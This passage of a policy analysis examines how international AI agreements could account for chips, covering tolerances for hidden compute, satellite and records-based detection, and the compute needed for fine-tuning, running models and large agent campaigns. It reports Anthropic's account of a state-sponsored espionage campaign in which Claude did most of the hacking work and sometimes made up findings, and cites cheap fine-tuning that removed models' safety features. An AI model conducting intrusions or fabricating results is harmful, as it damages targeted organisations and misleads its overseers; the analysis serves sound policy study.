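Scher and colleagues reject a scheme in which owners submit chips voluntarily, because "PRC will assume the U.S. is hiding chips" and the United States will assume the same about China. They think this suspicion could undermine the whole agreement. But the secret project they fear is one to build superintelligence, which a frontier tolerance is meant to rule out. If the parties have set the tolerance correctly, a rival that hides as many chips as the tolerance allows still can't train a forbidden model in the time assumed.

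Rivals might still raise the fairly weak objection that the hidden chips would give the other side a head start if the agreement collapsed. A country that quit could also seize its declared chips, and the largest powers have millions of those. A more serious concern is that the other side would run thousands of copies of an existing hacking model on the hidden chips. But a state with millions of declared chips could run the copies on those instead, unless inspectors also check what the declared chips are running, which a frontier-only agreement need not require.

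Progress in algorithms is a harder problem for the frontier-only side. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same research, the transformer architecture behind today's language models accounts for a 7.2-fold saving. At the threefold rate, a tolerance of 79,000 H100s would have to fall to about 26,000 after one year and 8,800 after two to keep covering the same capability. In just under two years, it would drop below 10,000, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much less effective. A frontier tolerance that looks reassuring when the parties sign could therefore shrink to a level that inspectors can't verify, unless the agreement also slows research, as the MIRI draft would.

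A tighter tolerance would have the same problem. Suppose the parties promised that no more than 100 chips were missing anywhere, but inspectors could only be confident of finding sites with at least 10,000 chips. Each side would still suspect the other of hiding thousands, and could now also make a formal accusation whenever the accounts didn't balance, which would happen often.

A tolerance of a hundred chips would put China in breach from the first day, before anyone had decided to cheat. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country, and its government may not know where they all are. The United States could then either ignore the breach, which would show everyone that the tolerance isn't enforced, or treat an honest failure as a hostile act. The best answer to the legitimacy argument is that a tolerance too strict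 for accounting to meet also destroys trust, as soon as somebody checks.

### Ammunition for opponents at home

The claim about domestic opponents has the best published support. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an August article on the defence website War on the Rocks, considers an imaginary agreement between the United States and China. Each side would have to declare any training run above a certain amount of compute in advance and allow it to be monitored. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, which a joint secretariat would compare with chip inventories. The secretariat could ask for access when something looked wrong.

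The bargain provides warning but doesn't limit how far either side can go. Daley assumes that both governments fear surprise more than they value secrecy. He concedes that a country that expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join.

He argues that even willing governments could get caught in a loop:

1. A monitor who checks the size of a training run may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do military work, and how a laboratory organises its training. Better AI analysis makes stored records more revealing later.
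2. The inspected side therefore restricts what it hands over.
3. Restricted data leaves doubt about compliance, and domestic politicians and security officials use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Inspectors need more access to meet the higher standard, which revives the fear of spying.

For the third step, Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which opponents of a test ban treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject it. He expects opponents of an AI agreement to do the same, and he expects some of their technical demands to be "killer amendments" in disguise.

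Daley writes about training runs and doesn't discuss missing chips or misuse, but his argument easily applies here. A senator opposed to the agreement could say it lets China hide 79,000 of the world's best chips, which would alarm many people with no view on AI policy.

The senator would still object under a stricter tolerance. If the number were 790, he would ask how anybody knew that the real figure wasn't 50,000, and inspectors would need much more intrusive access to answer him. His colleagues on the military committees would object to that access. A low tolerance therefore contributes to Daley's loop by leading inspectors to demand more access, and a high one does so by leaving doubt for opponents to exploit.

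His remedies resemble publishing a tolerance more than tightening it. He wants "residual uncertainty explicit enough that the finish line becomes harder to move opportunistically". He proposes that jointly trusted experts test evasion methods against threat models agreed in advance and publish their conclusions with confidence intervals. He would also design monitoring so that the inspected side can verify that it reveals whether that side is complying and as little else as possible, though he calls it conjecture whether this can work against a nation-state. A tolerance that anyone can derive from the agreement's cap would fit this approach, because opponents would have to attack the derivation.

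But the derivation only shows why 79,000 hidden chips can't produce a new frontier model. Daley himself warns that training compute is not a permanent measure of danger, since a model can gain abilities without a new training run by doing more computation when it answers. And if the senator asks why it is acceptable for China to use those chips for cyberattacks, supporters can only say that other controls will deal with the attacks. Political support for a high tolerance therefore depends heavily on whether those controls work.

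### How far the MIRI draft goes

Critics who want a tighter regime need one that covers much smaller clusters. The MIRI draft of November 2025 has the lowest thresholds of the published proposals that give numbers. It is an example of how such a regime could be designed, but it doesn't support the critics' argument, because Scher and colleagues don't base their case for it on legitimacy, or mainly on misuse.

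The rules on training have three levels. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the inspectorate. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit the code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is banned. That limit is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 (roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025.

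The threshold of 16 H100s for declaring a cluster follows from these limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak speed. (The five years given earlier assumed slower 16-bit arithmetic.) They also wanted to spare hobbyists, and they admit that clusters this small would be hard to find. The inspectorate could lower the threshold later, perhaps to eight.

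States would register the biggest clusters first:

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

*From the staged plan of Scher and colleagues, rounded.*

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the deadlines closely match the time a cluster of each size would need to break the cap. That makes sense for a plan aimed at the frontier, but one aimed at misuse could hardly wait two years to deal with small clusters if those are what misusers need.

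On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Large sites could mostly keep operating where they are, while clusters below 1,000 would have to move. Scher and colleagues expect to register most of the world's chips quickly, because a few large sites hold most of them, but they acknowledge that a gradual approach gives states more chances to hide the rest. The draft's main text gives states 120 days to consolidate every cluster above the threshold, but its staged plan allows two years.

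Even this agreement lets each owner keep fewer than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, provided the owner doesn't network them into something larger, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for banned training. States would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales and spot new clusters. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip but decided against it, partly because they don't expect many chips to remain outside declared facilities once states have catalogued the clusters. But the draft sets no limit on the total, so a thousand owners with 15 H100s each could lawfully keep 15,000 out of inspectors' view.

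Even declared chips could still be misused. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. They suggest, among other methods, connecting chips with slow network cables so that they can run models but can't train them. This would be a sensible way to stop frontier training, but a hacker would still be able to run an existing model. A government that joined because it feared misuse would accept a register of nearly all its AI chips without getting assurance that they weren't being misused.

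### Tiers and layers

An agreement can also set several thresholds and respond differently at each. *Taking control*, an early scheme by Miotti and Wasil (2023), would forbid development above a "moratorium threshold", regulate it above a lower "danger threshold", and leave everything below that alone. An international body would adjust the thresholds as algorithms improved. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also describes versions in which only a joint international laboratory could work above a set level, which is 10²³ FLOP in one version and 10²⁴ in another.

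Later proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre also use tiers, with the caps in the earlier table, and apply them to processing speed as well. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above their speed cap of about 25,000 H100s and regulate any cluster faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 250 H100s.

Tiers could apply to the tolerance as well as to declared clusters. Under the speed limits of Miotti and colleagues, for example, a gap of more than 25,000 H100s could count as a suspected violation, while a gap between 250 and 25,000 could oblige a state to explain itself and accept more inspections. This would weaken the claim that a high tolerance is permission, because a state with 10,000 missing chips would be questioned, though not accused of a violation. It would also fit Daley's recommendation of graduated consequences. Inspectors would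 still miss many small gaps and would have to acknowledge this.

Tiers can also extend to fine-tuning. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, however little compute they take. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* counts fine-tuning towards a model's total training compute. If someone spends a few hundred dollars adapting a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the result counts as more than 10²⁶ FLOP and falls in the licensed tier. This formally brings cheap changes to powerful models under the agreement, but inspectors would seldom know about them, and the rule would mostly bind companies that already obey the law. Preventing misuse isn't the main purpose of these plans, and *A Narrow Path* gives its aim as preventing human extinction.

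Chatham House proposes layering different controls instead of setting several levels of one. Its April commentary, which concerns American export controls and not a treaty, argues that chips are no longer a reliable chokepoint. It would combine compute thresholds for training, limits on who may run a model, for what queries and at what scale, and checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to evade all three at once. The commentary adds that the layers only work if allies share them, since evasion tends to happen in the gaps between national rules.

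This is quite close to the frontier-only view, because the compute threshold deals with training and the other two layers deal with use. But the layers are less independent than they look. Someone with a copy of a model's weights and a private server escapes two of them at once, because he doesn't need a cloud account and never sends a query to the model's developer. Hidden chips matter for misuse in this case, and critics can fairly say that accounting for them would add some protection.

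### What wider accounting could add against misuse

Many people who use AI chips rent them from cloud companies. Customer checks, usually called "know your customer" after banking rules, would make those companies find out who is renting. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended such a scheme to the US government. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that providers can already monitor and control how much compute each customer uses, because they bill for it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for an agreement, and only two include these checks, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues.

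A scheme aimed at the frontier could ignore small customers. Eight H100s rented for a month deliver about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring. A scheme that also targeted misuse would have to make providers check the identity of nearly everyone who rents a server, and a careful criminal could still use a front company or split the work between providers. Billing records also show only how much a customer computed, not the purpose. The checks would probably deter some people and help investigators after an attack, which is worthwhile but far from prevention.

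Chip accounting makes these checks more useful. A regulator can punish a cloud company with registered chips for renting to anyone who pays. A company with smuggled chips has no licence to lose, and its customers may prefer it for that reason. If inspectors registered more chips, there would be fewer places to rent without giving a name. A tolerance of tens of thousands of H100s could leave room for a sizeable anonymous market, and preventing that is probably the strongest practical reason for accounting to go further than limiting frontier advancement requires. Finding businesses that rent chips to strangers is also easier than finding every small stock, because they have to advertise somehow, and an undercover inspector can pose as a customer.

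Customer checks do little to stop misuse by a government that controls the cloud company, but monitoring at declared data centres could do more. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into finding undeclared uses of declared clusters and finding undeclared clusters. If verifiers could do both, and could also trust the declarations, they could check claims about what a state had not done, including large-scale deployment of existing models. A government would then have to use hidden chips to run a big hacking operation, and the number of hidden chips the agreement tolerates would limit the operation's size.

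Special hardware might eventually allow much finer monitoring of declared chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine agreements meant mainly to set international safety norms and manage malicious use. States would fit their data-centre chips with secure processors that can prove which rules the chips have followed. In the simpler version, the hardware only verifies compliance, and other states retaliate if a government breaks the rules or stops providing proof. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* suggests metering, in which a chip needs fresh permission after a certain amount of training or inference and stops working without it.

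These devices are some way off. Ansari reports an assessment that puts on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness", with no functional prototypes. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five more years to develop versions that could withstand a capable state cheating in secret, and then more time to build new chips or retrofit old ones. The simpler agreement that Aarne and Petrie describe would cover "at least a significant fraction" of data-centre chips, so even a regime designed around malicious use would leave some out. Whether those chips matter depends on how many a malicious user needs.

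## How much compute misuse needs

The argument for a frontier-only tolerance begins with the premise that misuse needs few chips. How few depends on the job, and whether accounting could find them depends on who holds them. Somebody who wants to misuse a model has three routes:

- He can use a model that its provider serves over the internet, on the provider's chips.
- He can obtain a model's weights, by download or theft, and rent chips to run them.
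- He can obtain the weights and run them on chips of his own.

### Misuse on the provider's chips

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while human operators picked the targets and approved the main steps. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified the authorities.

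The group needed accounts with Anthropic, but no AI chips of its own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies own nearly all the computing capacity that Anthropic and OpenAI use. These companies' chips are among the easiest in the world to count, and inspectors could have accounted for every one of them without hindering the campaign.

Anthropic hasn't published how much compute the group used, but it describes peaks of several operations per second, which allows a rough estimate. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Active parameters are the weights it uses for any one token, which in many current models are a small fraction of the total. Suppose the group sent five requests a second, each 10,000 tokens long, to a model with 49 billion active parameters. Processing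 them would take about 4.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or a dozen H100s at the rate assumed earlier. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, but even the higher figure would be a tiny fraction of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

This is one company's account of how somebody misused its product, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic also says that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so doing a large share of the work doesn't mean it was responsible for a large share of the success. But the point about chips doesn't depend on how good the attack was. The case also wasn't a one-off. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware research, lists 37 labels like GTG-1002 under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, although the labels alone don't show what each group did.

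### Misuse on rented chips

A misuser with a copy of the weights can avoid the model's provider, but he still has to deal with a cloud company if he rents chips. That company's chips can be fully accounted for too. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record how much compute each customer uses, the type of chip, how the chips are connected, and their power and network use. Customer checks could also cover who ultimately owns the business and what it wants the chips for.

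Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. The company wouldn't have to look at the customer's code or data. This could work well for large training runs, but small-scale misuse would fall well below the warning level. The MIRI draft caps further training at 10²³ FLOP, or about 69,000 H100-hours. A warning at 1% of that cap would come after about 690 H100-hours, while the fine-tuning job in the next example takes about 20.

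### What fine-tuning takes

The usual rule of thumb for training, which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also uses, gives the compute for fine-tuning:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good test case. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes it as the flagship open-weight model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, released in April 2026. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. NVIDIA (2026) lists 1.65 trillion for an August version, also with 49 billion active.

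Suppose somebody fine-tunes this model on 100 million tokens, about as much text as a thousand novels. That takes 6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁸, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one H100 would need about 73,500 seconds, or roughly 20 hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that costs about $60.

The assumed speed isn't demanding. It is about a fifth of the H100's specified peak in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI gives as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. An operator who reached only a quarter of the assumed speed would need 80 H100-hours, costing about $245.

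Memory is a bigger complication, because the whole model has to fit in the chips' memory during training, including the parameters that are inactive for a given token. Conventional fine-tuning of every parameter takes about 16 bytes per parameter. For 1.6 trillion parameters, that is about 26 terabytes, or the memory of some 320 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. In theory, those chips would finish the job in four minutes. Other methods need less memory, not much more than running the model, because they keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones. Twenty H100-hours therefore means using dozens or hundreds of chips for a short time rather than one chip for a day. That makes renting attractive, because it gives access to 320 chips for an afternoon without having to buy them.

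DeepSeek originally trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, before any later refinement. By the same formula, that training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 330,000 times as much as the example uses. This ratio is calculated from the published specifications and is not DeepSeek's own estimate.

Researchers more often publish the cost of fine-tuning than its share of the original compute. The best-known figures predate 2025, so they describe older models. Researchers spent $200 removing the safety features of Llama 2 Chat. In a 2024 study cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), researchers compromised a commercial model's safeguards through the provider's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. For current models, Gomes gives no percentage but says that the most dangerous modifications need negligible compute. European guidelines place duties on those who modify a model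 only if the change is significant, so Gomes expects these modifications to escape the duties. The MIRI draft's cap on further training is about 3,400 times the compute in the example.

Teaching a model a new skill usually costs more. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training an AI research assistant for about $1,700. The project used eight A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, for three GPU-hours of ordinary fine-tuning and 750 of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores they receive. Outside AI services accounted for $180 of the budget, and the rest implies a price of about $2 per chip-hour. Even at the A100s' full specified speed, the total would have been below 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring. A comparable earlier project cost more than $30,000, so the price varies a lot with the training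 method.

### What running a model takes

Anyone who runs a model privately has to fit it into memory. At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fill about 12.5 of them. Since H100s usually come in servers of eight, running the model would in practice take 16, which leaves some memory for the text it is working on.

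*Mistral Large 4* (2026), from the French company Mistral AI, describes an open-weight model of about this size, with 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. The model's weights would fill 1,050 of the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on two servers with eight H100s each. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Renting them at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $35,000 a month.

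Published set-ups for a smaller model, Mistral Large 3, match this arithmetic. With 675 billion parameters, it is slightly too large for one server of eight H100s at 8 bits. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends eight H200s, which have more memory, or four of the newer B200s at 4 bits. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* says one server of eight H100s or A100s can run the 4-bit version. Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion parameters, needs only four GPUs, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*.

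| Open-weight model | Total parameters | Eight-H100 servers at 8 bits | Eight-H100 servers at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3 | 2 |

*Calculated from the size of the weights alone, at 640 gigabytes per server. A server cost about $250,000 in 2025.*

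DeepSeek already stores most of the weights of V4-Pro, its largest model, at 4 bits, so two servers with 16 H100s in total should be enough to run it. That is also the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave undeclared. Its owner could run almost any open-weight model without breaking the strictest published rule on declaring chips, though he would have little memory left for serving many users or processing very long documents.

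The number of chips needed for a given level of ability is also falling. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, reports that a new base model with 552 billion parameters performs about as well as V4-Pro's base model, which has 1.6 trillion. If so, the memory needed to hold such a model at the same precision fell by about two-thirds in five months. DeepSeek ran this comparison itself, and independent testers may find a larger gap between the two models.

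Most lone criminals couldn't afford half a million dollars, but an organised gang could, and a government could easily. Export controls might not stop the purchase either. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At the price Scher and colleagues give, that would buy about 5,000 H100s, enough for 320 clusters of 16. Smaller models don't need data-centre chips, since free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions on ordinary home computers, which most accounting schemes would exclude.

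The premise holds for a single training job or a few copies of a model. A misuser needs at most a few dozen chips, and may not need any of their own.

### Campaigns large enough to notice

A government could want much more than a few copies. It might run thousands of AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, against another country's networks for months. Gomes's classification of threats lists covert large-scale deployment separately from the removal of safeguards, and the compute involved is a good reason to do so. Its size follows from a simple formula:

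chips = (agents ÷ agents per copy) × chips per copy

One copy of a model can serve many agents at once. The number depends on how fast the agents work and how much text each must keep in memory. The table is based on an assumed 16 H100s per copy and two illustrative values for the number of agents per copy.

| Agents working at once | H100s if each copy serves 100 | H100s if each copy serves 10 |
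|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 100,000 | 16,000 | 160,000 |

A thousand agents would be easy to hide on either assumption. It is unclear whether ten thousand would be, because Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to weaken sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A hundred thousand agents would need at least 16,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide together at one site.

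Between those extremes, a tolerance set purely by the frontier would lose some protection against misuse. Inspectors might well find a hidden site with 16,000 H100s, but under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP they would have no grounds to treat it as a suspected violation, because it is only a fifth of the tolerance. The much tighter MIRI cap would close this gap.

The exception may not come up often. Under the assumptions used for GTG-1002, a campaign a hundred times as large, against 3,000 organisations at once, would take about 1,200 H100s. A patient attacker could also use fewer chips and take longer. Better hardware also makes a campaign harder to find. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, which they consider too little to reveal a secret data centre. They also report that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, 6 megawatts would power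 the equivalent of 12,800 H100s two years later.

Large campaigns need people too, unless the agents become much more independent. In two examples from the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic describes a few minutes of human review, at most 20, for one to six hours of work by Claude. If each agent needed five minutes of attention for every three hours of work, one operator could supervise about 36 agents, and 10,000 agents would need about 280 operators on every shift. An organisation of that size could have whistleblowers and leave traces in hiring records, so inspectors might learn of the campaign before they found its chips.

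A government could also run the agents on declared chips that nobody monitors, so the exception matters most for governments whose declared chips are few or closely monitored.

### Where misuse and frontier work overlap

So far, the calculations have treated misuse and frontier advancement as separate activities, but reinforcement learning on an existing model can be both. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying only reinforcement learning to a finished base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model improved throughout training and began to check its own reasoning and try alternative approaches without examples to copy. Anyone who downloaded the same base model could in principle have attempted this without repeating the expensive original training.

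Such training can take far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports an experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 512 AI chips. Each step took about 50 minutes, or 427 chip-hours, more than 20 times what the entire fine-tuning example used. If each chip sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a quarter of the rate assumed for an H100, the run would exceed the MIRI draft's cap on further training after about 650 steps, or a little over three weeks. A 512-chip cluster is still very small by frontier developers' standards, and far below the size inspectors could expect to find.

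Researchers haven't settled how far reinforcement learning can improve a model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed compute budgets between original training and reinforcement learning. With small budgets, it was better to use most of the compute for original training, because reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak starting point. The best share for reinforcement learning rose as budgets grew. This suggests that somebody who starts from a strong open-weight model could gain a lot from reinforcement learning, since the developer has already done the original training, which matters most when compute is limited.

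In the same experiments, however, the models became better at solving a problem on the first attempt, but the larger ones hardly improved at solving it at least once in 16 attempts. They may have become more reliable at problems they could already solve without learning to solve harder ones. The smallest of these models had only 20 million parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models. Greater reliability might still be enough for a misuser, because an agent that succeeds on the first attempt needs less supervision and fewer chips.

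Inspectors would also find it harder to tell whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, the distinction with which monitoring of declared chips starts under the MIRI draft. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into three parts: generating attempts, scoring them, and updating the model. Generating attempts is inference, and so is scoring them when another model does it. A hidden site built to run agents could therefore switch to training with much the same equipment. DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined them into one model. A violator could similarly train each specialist at a different small site.

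The tolerance leaves room for a great deal of further training on existing models. Five thousand hidden H100s could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, more than six times the compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's original training, and all of it could go to reinforcement learning on that model. Nobody knows whether the result would surpass the best existing systems. Either way, the training would stay under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and the missing chips would be well within the tolerance. Drafters who count such work as frontier advancement need a separate, lower cap on further training, as in the MIRI draft. But eight H100s can reach that cap in a year, and running Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits takes sixteen.

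## How small a hidden stock of chips inspectors can find

Inspectors searching for eight or sixteen undeclared chips would have almost no evidence to follow. Sixteen H100s fit in a cabinet or two and draw about 16 kilowatts. Larger stocks are easier to find. Inspectors can look for the building, which needs electricity and cooling in proportion to the chips inside, or they can follow the records of manufacturers, shippers and buyers. Smaller buildings are harder to spot, but the size of the stock matters less in a search of records. Inspectors can trace the owner of a single server from an invoice, or miss a thousand servers because an invoice was false.

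### What a building gives away

Koopmanschap and Barten examine sites of different sizes to see where the search for hidden chips fails, assuming each H100 draws about one kilowatt. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside, where a satellite can photograph it.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Satellite images | Electricity records |
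|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Reliable if nobody hides the site | Large, steady load, shared with some heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Mostly reliable if nobody hides the site | One of perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres this large, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Looks like a hospital or hotel | One of somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus similar businesses |
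| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioners | Nothing distinctive | One of millions of commercial customers |

*Based on the analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten; the power and cooling for 100,000 are scaled up from their smaller sites.*

Cooling towers are the main clue to a hidden chip site in satellite images, but they disappear somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 chips because they only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. A row of tall cooling towers beside such a small building looks odd, since only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

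Electricity records can also help inspectors find hidden chips, because a data centre draws a high and steady load day and night, while most offices and shops use far less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average, so a 10 MW load isn't enough to identify an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten see electricity records mainly as a complement to satellites, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still have unusual electricity use.

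The number of candidate sites matters as much as the quality of the clues. An inspectorate that visited ten sites a week could visit 1,325 data centres in about two and a half years, but it would need 19 to 58 years to visit all of the world's estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. These counts are estimates from Pilz and Heim's 2023 study of the industry. They include only buildings labelled as data centres, and they probably miss many Chinese ones.

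Other methods help less with the first search. Aircraft can photograph a building in much finer detail than satellites, but a government can close its airspace. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but someone must already suspect the site and place them nearby. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because a training run's heavy traffic stays on the data centre's internal network.

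### How firm the figure of 10,000 is

The best direct evidence on satellite detection comes from Joshua Clymer's 2025 *Data Center Classifier*, a program for recognising data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four small data centres are a small sample, since a program that caught half of all such sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. A perfect score on large data centres also doesn't show how many warehouses and factories the program would wrongly flag. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis. They argue that it is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not to show where detection stops working. Inspectors who put in more effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence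 agencies may have abilities that they don't publish.

The limit also depends on how much power a site draws, not directly on its computing capacity, so a site drawing the same power can hide more capacity as chips become more efficient. At the rate of improvement that Scher and Thiergart report, a 10 MW site could hold 79,000 H100-equivalents after about four and a half years, which is the whole tolerance under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. The improvement only helps a violator who can get new chips, so tracking chips as they leave the factory also helps keep the search for hidden sites effective.

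All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents hidden by a government, though hiding the largest would be difficult. They admit that they haven't studied concealment in depth and that the range is very uncertain. The range is still a serious problem for the frontier-only view, because it includes 79,000 H100s. A government can also limit several of the methods inspectors might use by refusing overflights and withholding electricity records.

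A violator could also split the chips among smaller sites. Eight sites of just under 10,000 H100s each could together hold 79,000, and satellites might miss them all. But if inspectors had an independent 20% chance of learning about each site some other way, such as from a whistleblower, they would have an 83% chance of finding at least one. A violator working against a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only one site of 790 H100s, and inspectors with the same odds would probably miss it.

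### Following the paper trail

Records can lead inspectors to chips that no satellite could distinguish from a supermarket's refrigeration. Outsiders have also learned most of what they know about the existing stock from records. Epoch AI can name the owners of most of the world's frontier AI chips, but has identified the facilities that house only 15% of them, or about three million. Its catalogue covers only large data centres that it could confirm from public sources, so the 15% isn't a detection rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a wider survey, compiled public data on more than 500 systems but estimates that it captured only 10–20% of AI supercomputers.

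A missing address matters much less when the owner is known, because inspectors can ask the owner where the chips are. Of the 4.5 million chips Epoch AI couldn't assign to a named company, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the roughly one million chips they expect to remain untraced as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is weak because it is more than twelve times the loosest tolerance.

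Trade records can reveal very small diversions of chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used them to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is close to the 2025 price of one server with eight H100s. The average shipment was therefore about as small as a misuser might need.

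But investigators found these shipments after the chips had moved, and a customs entry doesn't show where a chip is today. Nobody knows how many similar shipments they missed. An agreement needs some assurance that no chips have gone astray, and records are much better at revealing missing chips than at ruling them out. Records would be more useful if governments collected them systematically. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US export-control agency keep track of sales of American chips.

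### Chips smuggled to China

American export controls are the largest test of the paper trail so far. The United States has banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

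Since nobody can observe the total directly, Epoch AI estimated it from both ends of the smuggling route.

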